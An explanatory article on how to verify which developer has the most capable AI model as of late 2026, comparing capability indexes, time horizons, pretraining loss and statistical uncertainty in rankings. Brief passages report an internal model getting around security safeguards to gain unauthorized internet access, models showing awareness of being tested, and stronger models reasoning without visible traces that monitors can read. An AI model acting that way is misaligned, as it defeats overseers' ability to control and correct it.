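# Verifying who has the most capable AI system, and how uncertainty about it should affect safety decisions

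## What the claim means and which decisions rest on it

Verifying who has the most capable AI system means using evidence that others can check to establish which developer's AI is ahead and by how much. Companies make claims about who is ahead when they launch products, and governments make them about whole countries. Often the answer affects little beyond sales and prestige, but some safety decisions depend on it. A company that believes it is a year ahead can expect to keep its lead if it stops to test for a few months, but if it believes a careless rival is three weeks behind, it may decide that it has to keep going.

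The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce text, computer code and actions on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, along with the company's decision to postpone its next training run.

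### How developers build, test and release a model

Developers train a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its developer tracks the average prediction error, known as the pretraining loss (lower is better). In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. The article's charts show how much this stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three Anthropic models from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The index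 is a single number fitted to results on many tests. These figures come from an account of the charts by a Chinese technology outlet, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Testers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability, and models improve beyond that range. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 was at 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the test. MMLU therefore can't show whether two models that both score 92% are equally capable or very different in ability. Newer tests have not solved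 this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A model's score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by improving its prompts, tools and scaffold (the software that lets it take many steps and act on the results). The capability that matters for safety is what a model can do when its users have made this effort. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate predictions for low and high elicitation. It treats the low-elicitation predictions as conservative because they assume an agent that nobody has optimized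 and that uses no extra computing time.

Release is a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organizations, and kept its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's staff had been using Astra for weeks by then. An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained and may be using internally but has not made available to the public.

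### What has to be fixed before the claim is true or false

A claim to have "the most capable AI system in the world" is true or false only once someone specifies the system, the abilities, the tools and spending, the date and the rivals. Each of these can change the answer, which is easiest to see in the developers' own launch material.

For most customers, Fable 5.2 includes safeguards that send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* therefore gives Mythos 5.2's scores on the cybersecurity rows, so part of the column headed "Fable 5.2" describes a system that most customers cannot use. On a test of scientific research where the table lists both versions, the scores are close, at 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

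The choice of abilities matters more. Fable 5.2 has the top score on most rows of that table, but on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. On one rating of knowledge work, Anthropic's own everyday model, Opus 5.5, beats Fable by 1800 points to 1785. When no model leads on every measure, calling one "most capable" requires either naming an ability or choosing a rule for combining abilities, and people can reasonably disagree about the rule.

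Rankings also depend on how much is spent running each model. Anthropic reports most scores at each model's highest effort setting, but its figure for Gemini 4 Carbon on one coding test comes from a medium setting, which may understate what Gemini can do. OpenAI emphasizes cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer model GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Buyers may care most about ability per dollar, but for safety it is usually more useful to know what a system can do when someone spends freely, since a determined attacker might do so, as might a company using the model to speed up its own research.

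Claims about which system is most capable can go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a score of 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a science test, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test. If both companies used the same figure for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 77%, and Anthropic's lead on the test lasted eight days.

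The table compares Claude with two outside models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and several rows have no outside score. It includes no Chinese model. A developer's claim can also cover rivals it has not tested. In September, OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Anthropic already had an unreleased model from August that scored 175.8 on its index, slightly above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1, its newest public model at the time. OpenAI presumably meant the models it could access.

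In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". This claim names a system and compares it with every other model in the world, but it does not specify a test or budget for "intelligent" or limit the comparison to released models. It also includes a claim about safety, because "aligned" means roughly that a model does what its developers and users intend. To show that Astra is more aligned than a competitor, OpenAI compares it with a single model, Fable 5.1, on OpenAI's internal benchmark.

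Google was more careful. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduces "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". "Our strongest" compares Gemini only with Google's earlier models. "State-of-the-art" also compares it with other companies' models, but only on cybersecurity and long tasks, and without specifying the tests, tools or rivals. The same announcement calls Gemini 4 Carbon "our next frontier model", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly describes "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". A frontier model is in the leading group but isn't necessarily first.

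Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as "our most capable generally available model for technical fields", which makes no comparison with other companies' models. The qualifier "generally available" matters because an internal model from September had already scored 181.8 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also uses a shorter line without the qualifier, "Our most capable model for technical work". As far as a general index can settle a claim about technical work, the shorter line is true only if "model" means one that customers can use.

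Companies can also imply that they have the most capable AI system by warning of its dangers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report published by deeplearning.ai, some observers thought Anthropic stressed the dangers of its Mythos models to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

### Four claims that people run together

"We have the best released model" is the most modest of the general claims, and outsiders can test it, because anyone with an account can run the models side by side. The result may not last. In November 2025 Yi Tay, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the new Gemini 3 the "best model in the world, by a crazy wide margin". Independent testing supported the claim that it was the best. VentureBeat reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on its index, with a score of 73. Google's previous model had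 ranked ninth, with 60, and another company could have made a similar jump a few weeks later.

The claim "We have the best model in one domain" is narrower, so it is often easier to support. In OpenAI's view, no other model is as good for scientific work as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company pointed to new highs on two science benchmarks. A skeptic can at least argue about whether those tests resemble what scientists do. A lead in one domain may not carry over to another, and companies do not always advertise the domains that matter most for safety, such as cyberattack, biology and AI research itself.

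The claim "We have the best model of any kind" covers unreleased models, for which outsiders lack most of the evidence they have about released ones. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI companies. The companies cannot see inside one another either. Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November that scored 186.3 on the index. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, but Anthropic does not know its score. OpenAI has published that model's pretraining loss, but measured it on its own collection of code, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic's.

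Unlike the other claims, "no rival will soon match this" is a forecast about time. The report uses "lead" to mean the time a rival would need to reach a developer's current capability, usually given in months. A company can rank first on every test and still have a lead of only two weeks.

Safety decisions mostly depend on this forecast. Suppose a company has trained a powerful model, suspects it has a flaw, and would need three months to find and repair it. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the company can make the repair and still be ahead. If the rival is one month behind, it will overtake the company during the repair, perhaps with a model that has a worse version of the same flaw. The right decision may differ between the two cases, even though the company's rank when it decides is the same.

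It is also the hardest of the four to support. According to 机器之心's figures, Anthropic had an internal model at 175.8 on its index in August, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, in November. These figures don't establish that Anthropic leads by three months, because they compare an unreleased model with a released one. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If OpenAI's unreleased model would score about 186, Anthropic's lead is zero, and if it would score 190, Anthropic is behind.

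Even someone who knew exactly which developer leads today would have to guess who will lead later. A rival may be halfway through a training run that will put it ahead. Outsiders can't reliably judge this from its spending. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that people have tended to overestimate the computing power used to train Anthropic's models. A lead could also end overnight if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer's speed now depends partly on how much AI accelerates its own research, which is difficult to judge even with privileged access. METR's staff examined this inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that much of the evidence they could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

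### Decisions that may turn on a lead

A developer considering whether to delay training has to ask what it would lose by waiting. Its reason for delaying may have nothing to do with rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. But what a developer loses by delaying does depend on rivals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The same reasoning is applied to states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under that argument, how much delay is acceptable depends on how far behind those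 states are.

How much a lead matters to the decision to release a model depends on which kind of risk the developer considers. Absolute risk is the risk that a system poses regardless of what other developers do. Several companies have safety frameworks that start from absolute risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to build biological weapons. Marginal risk is what a system adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If three rivals already sell models with the same dangerous ability, a fourth adds little risk, whereas the first company to release such a model adds all of it. A company that judges by marginal risk therefore needs to know its own position. It may introduce a new danger if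 it wrongly believes that others have matched its model, or withhold from defenders a tool that attackers can get elsewhere if it wrongly believes that it is alone.

A developer must also decide what to tell others. Publishing a safety method lets competitors adopt it, and Amodei argues that the leading company has the most power to move the others toward better practice, but also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Publishing evidence of capability may help rivals more directly by showing them how to catch up. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company with a real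 lead has the strongest reason to withhold such evidence, even though its claim is the one that most needs support.

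## How different tests are combined into one measure of capability

Ranking developers requires a common measure. A single benchmark can't provide one for long, because models come to score near its maximum and developers don't all report the same tests. Some researchers therefore fit a statistical index to results from many tests, and others average the scores from a chosen set. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using pretraining loss.

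### Fitting a capability index

Suppose one model has scores on a math test and a coding test, and another has scores on the same coding test and a biology test. A direct comparison can use only the coding test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method that uses all the scores. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and look for the values that best reproduce the known results. Their formula is:

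expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

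On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and models at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 should score 82%, 95% and 99%. The steps in capability are equal, but the first adds 32 points to the score and the last adds about 4, which is why a test such as MMLU stops distinguishing between strong models.

The method is related to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory uses right and wrong answers to each question, but Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on each benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable.

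The data contained 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802, so about four-fifths were missing. The researchers fitted the formula to the available scores without guessing the missing ones, and relied on overlaps between models and tests to link the rest. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The calculation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares program then adjusts them together to shrink the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged. To choose one set, the researchers fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1.

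The research organization Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The numbers are arbitrary, but a model's score roughly predicts how it will do on each test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scores about 142 on the index, and it got 78% on a mock math competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Epoch AI intends equal gaps on the scale to represent equal improvements. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

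The scale also allows a rough conversion from points to months, which are a better unit for claims about a lead. Epoch AI's record of leading scores lists GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so Astra's lead was worth about seven weeks of progress, before allowing for the error bars on both scores. Ho and colleagues had found a similarly close field a year earlier. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, or about four and a half months of progress, since the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year.

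Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change when results for other models are added. Few models do well on very new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects independent results. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the original paper, and two of its researchers were among the authors. But Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so others can check the calculation.

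### Anthropic's version and the Artificial Analysis index

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use. *Epoch AI*, a short reference note, describes the adaptation as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's. Anthropic's larger collection of tests may measure its newest models better than public benchmarks do, but outsiders can't recompute the result without the private scores.

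The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights itself instead of estimating the tests' difficulties from the data. An average is easier to understand than a fitted index, but it needs a result for every model on every test.

It also changes whenever the company changes which tests it includes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because the best models had saturated it. The company added a test of long office projects and a test of reasoning across 4,592 pages of PDFs. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions, which developers can't train on.

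Because of these changes, only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. Gemini 3 Pro led with 73 in November 2025. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 led with 66 on September 1, 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads with 65. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis made the index harder, not because models got worse.

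### How a change of weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A scores 90 on a math test and 60 on a coding test, and model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A averages 75 and B averages 72.5, so A ranks first. If coding counts twice as much as math, A averages 70 and B averages 73.3, so B ranks first. B leads whenever coding makes up more than about 57% of the total weight.

The weights in an index can change without anyone choosing new ones. If an index starts with one math test and one coding test, weighted equally, and later adds a second coding test with similar results, coding goes from half of the index to two-thirds. The same can happen in fitted indexes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. But a model that beats another on every test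 ranks higher under any positive weights, so a developer whose model wins on every relevant test has a much stronger claim than one whose model only has a higher average.

The leading models don't have that kind of advantage over each other. Epoch calculates separate indexes for math and software engineering, using the relevant tests from its general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in math and was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra, 167 to 164.

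### Whether one number is enough

A single ranking makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, and there is considerable evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues gave each model one capability number. These numbers explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues had not used in the fitting. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

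The remaining differences follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two factors account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One resembles general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and math, a mix common among Claude models.

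Trends can differ between skills too. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress around the time reasoning models appeared. Other metrics had accelerated, but an index built from WeirdML V2 had not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning had not focused on work under those conditions.

The evidence for a general factor is strongest when the models being compared were released far apart. Ho and colleagues' data run from Claude 2 and GPT-4 to GPT-5, and nearly every skill improved over that period, so one number captures much of the difference. Two models released in the same month are separated by little general progress, so their order depends more on what each is best at. Astra's math score was six points above its software score, a gap three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1.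 One number can therefore show that a developer is a year behind, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two close rivals is first.

The estimated gaps between models are also less reliable than their ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality in a similar way to track the price of AI services. Removing benchmarks flagged for possible contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, barely changed the ranking, with an agreement of 0.998. But it changed the gaps enough to alter the estimated annual price trend by 0.49 log points, against a headline fall of 0.73. A lead measured in months depends on those gaps, so the estimate of it can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable.

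### Time horizons

METR's time horizon replaces index points with a more familiar unit, human working time. METR assembles tasks, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and records whether a model succeeds. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The curve is the same S-shaped one that Ho and colleagues use, but with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

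The ranking can depend on how reliable a model has to be. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If model A has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.5, its 80% horizon is one hour. If model B has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is three hours. A is ahead for someone who can check the work and try again, but B is ahead for someone who needs it right the first time.

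Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation included an unintended penalty on β, which made the curves slightly too shallow. The mistake tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The choice of tasks seems to have mattered less. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, makes a more serious criticism. Two tasks that each take a person four hours may not be equally hard for a model, but METR's curve treats them as if they were. The reanalysis allows for this variation and concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. It also finds that four different growth curves fit the data equally well but produce different forecasts. Converting a gap in time horizons into a lead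 in months requires choosing one of these curves.

### Pretraining loss and the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss can be measured without benchmark questions. A developer takes text the model has not seen and records, at each step, the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, calculated by raising e to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, the same as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

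On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. As 机器之心 explains the argument, perplexity does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

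Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, and released OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

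The sevenfold speed-up in loss does not mean that capability is growing seven times faster. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable jump in Epoch's index. Capability can also improve with little change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

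Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, calling loss "an excellent research tool" but arguing that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models, for example, had equal loss but rising index scores. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The later o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

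Anthropic has an interest in this argument and most of the tests in its index are its own, so an outside check is useful. Ho and colleagues' estimates, which use Epoch's data, put the four OpenAI models in the same order: GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51.

Kaplan next objects that developers could manipulate pretraining loss. A company facing a limit could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate late in training or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so this would barely hurt the company. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or misreport the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a false report than manipulated loss. A company that wanted to appear more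 advanced would be tempted instead to train on text that resembled the test.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behavior if they design the tasks carelessly. Among four recent Claude models that entered this later stage of training together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated audits. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's opposing concern that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

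Even on a single text, the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. For example, two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets nine right with a loss of 0.55. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It gets only eight right, but its loss is 0.22 because it is more confident when it is correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) treats this problem mathematically.

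### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

The losses of OpenAI's November model (0.732) and Anthropic's model (0.225) do not show that Anthropic is ahead, because each company tested its models on its own private code, and predictable code produces a lower loss than unusual code. Anthropic also uses many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers the average loss per token.

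Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one company's software divides the passage into 400 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,000, the models' losses per token are 0.75 and 0.30. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would still need a shared test text that neither had used in training.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for now, only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared. Those shapes are very similar. Anthropic's loss fell 19%, from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 0.225 for its November 2026 model. OpenAI's also fell 19%, from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.732 in November 2026. This suggests that the two companies have improved at about the same pace, but it can't show which is ahead, because nobody outside the companies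 knows how their starting points compare.

### Who is first in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top places on the current measures, but in different orders.

| Measure | Leading released model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2 | Score of 65 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two | GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in September |
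| Anthropic's index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | First overall, but weak at software engineering |
| Pretraining loss | No ranking possible | Different text and different tokens |

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan, Megalaa and colleagues expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and AI self-improvement (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Software engineering is only one of the 11 fields, which helps explain how GPT-6.2 Astra can rank first overall despite doing poorly in it. Using different tests, Lee had found that the previous Astra model was also weaker than Fable at software engineering. Because two independent groups found this weakness, it probably reflects a real difference between the companies' models. If so, which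 of the two leaders ranks first depends heavily on how much weight an index gives software engineering.

First place on an index doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

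## How certain a first place can be

Every score in these rankings is an estimate, so a claim to be first can only be more or less probable. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, but in September Lee had reported Astra's score as 166. Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in, and it had also changed its statistical method. Astra's score rose by three points between the two reports, which is more than its two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's report.

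### What an interval says about a ranking

Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in December 2025, a score of 153.99, with a 90% interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The intervals of seven other models overlapped with this one, including those of GPT-5.2 (148.95 to 156.95) and Claude Opus 4.5 (146.57 to 152.57). The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 13 points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so Gemini 3 Pro's interval was as wide as about six months of progress.

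We can still rank two models with some confidence when their intervals overlap. Suppose they score 158 and 155, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 2 points, which is roughly what Gemini 3 Pro's interval implies. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points, so the three-point gap is about 1.06 standard errors. If the errors are also normally distributed and we have no other reason to favor either model, the higher scorer has about an 86% chance of being truly better.

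The size of the lead is much less certain. At 14 points a year, a three-point lead is about two and a half months of progress. But the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, so the higher scorer could be anywhere from six weeks behind to six and a half months ahead. A company that needs three months to repair a flaw can't tell from this whether its lead is long enough. To be 95% sure that it is ahead at all, it would need a gap of about 4.7 points, or four months of progress. If Amodei is right that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, gaps that large will be unusual.

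The errors in two models' scores are often correlated. When both models take the same tests, a batch of unusually easy questions raises both scores and barely changes the gap. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the example would raise the higher scorer's chance from 86% to 93%. Errors can also move the scores in opposite directions. An index that overweights coding raises Claude models' scores and lowers those of models that are better at math. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance would fall to 81%.

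When two models answer the same questions, testers can estimate the gap between them more precisely if they have the results for each question. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 75. If a tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the gap has a standard error of 5.9 points and A has an 80% chance of being better. But if both models got the same 70 questions right, A alone got another 10 right, and B alone got another 5, the standard error falls to 3.8 points and A's chance rises to 90%.

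The usual formula for such errors relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over large samples. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the formula usually makes error bars far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 30 questions on a test right, the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a model whose true success rate was only 90.5% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

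Epoch's new method directly estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as data come in. Barry (2026) presents it as a source of better-justified uncertainty estimates in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Bogaart and colleagues report that Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Switching methods changed the scores of strong models by only about one point on average.

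Being first also means beating every rival, which is harder than beating any one of them. In April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro led the index with 158, one point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and three ahead of Qwen3.5-Omni. With an independent standard error of 2 on each score, the chance that GPT-5.4 Pro was better was 64% against Gemini, 76% against Claude and 86% against Qwen, but only about 52% against all three at once.

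On a narrow test, first place can be close to certain. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covers a leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to rank models on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Fable's 95% interval was 1,246 to 1,297, and that of the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 1,176 to 1,232. The intervals don't overlap, and if the errors are independent, the chance that Fable is better at building these scenes is well over 99%.

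### Why the top score tends to be too high

A model's score is its true ability plus an error, and the model that comes first is more likely than the others to have had an error in its favor. Suppose four models all have a true ability of 160, and their scores have independent standard errors of 2. On average, the scores from highest to lowest will be about 162.1, 160.6, 159.4 and 157.9. The top score overstates the model's ability by about 2 points, or more than seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The model also appears to lead the runner-up by about 1.5 points, or five weeks, although the two are equally good.

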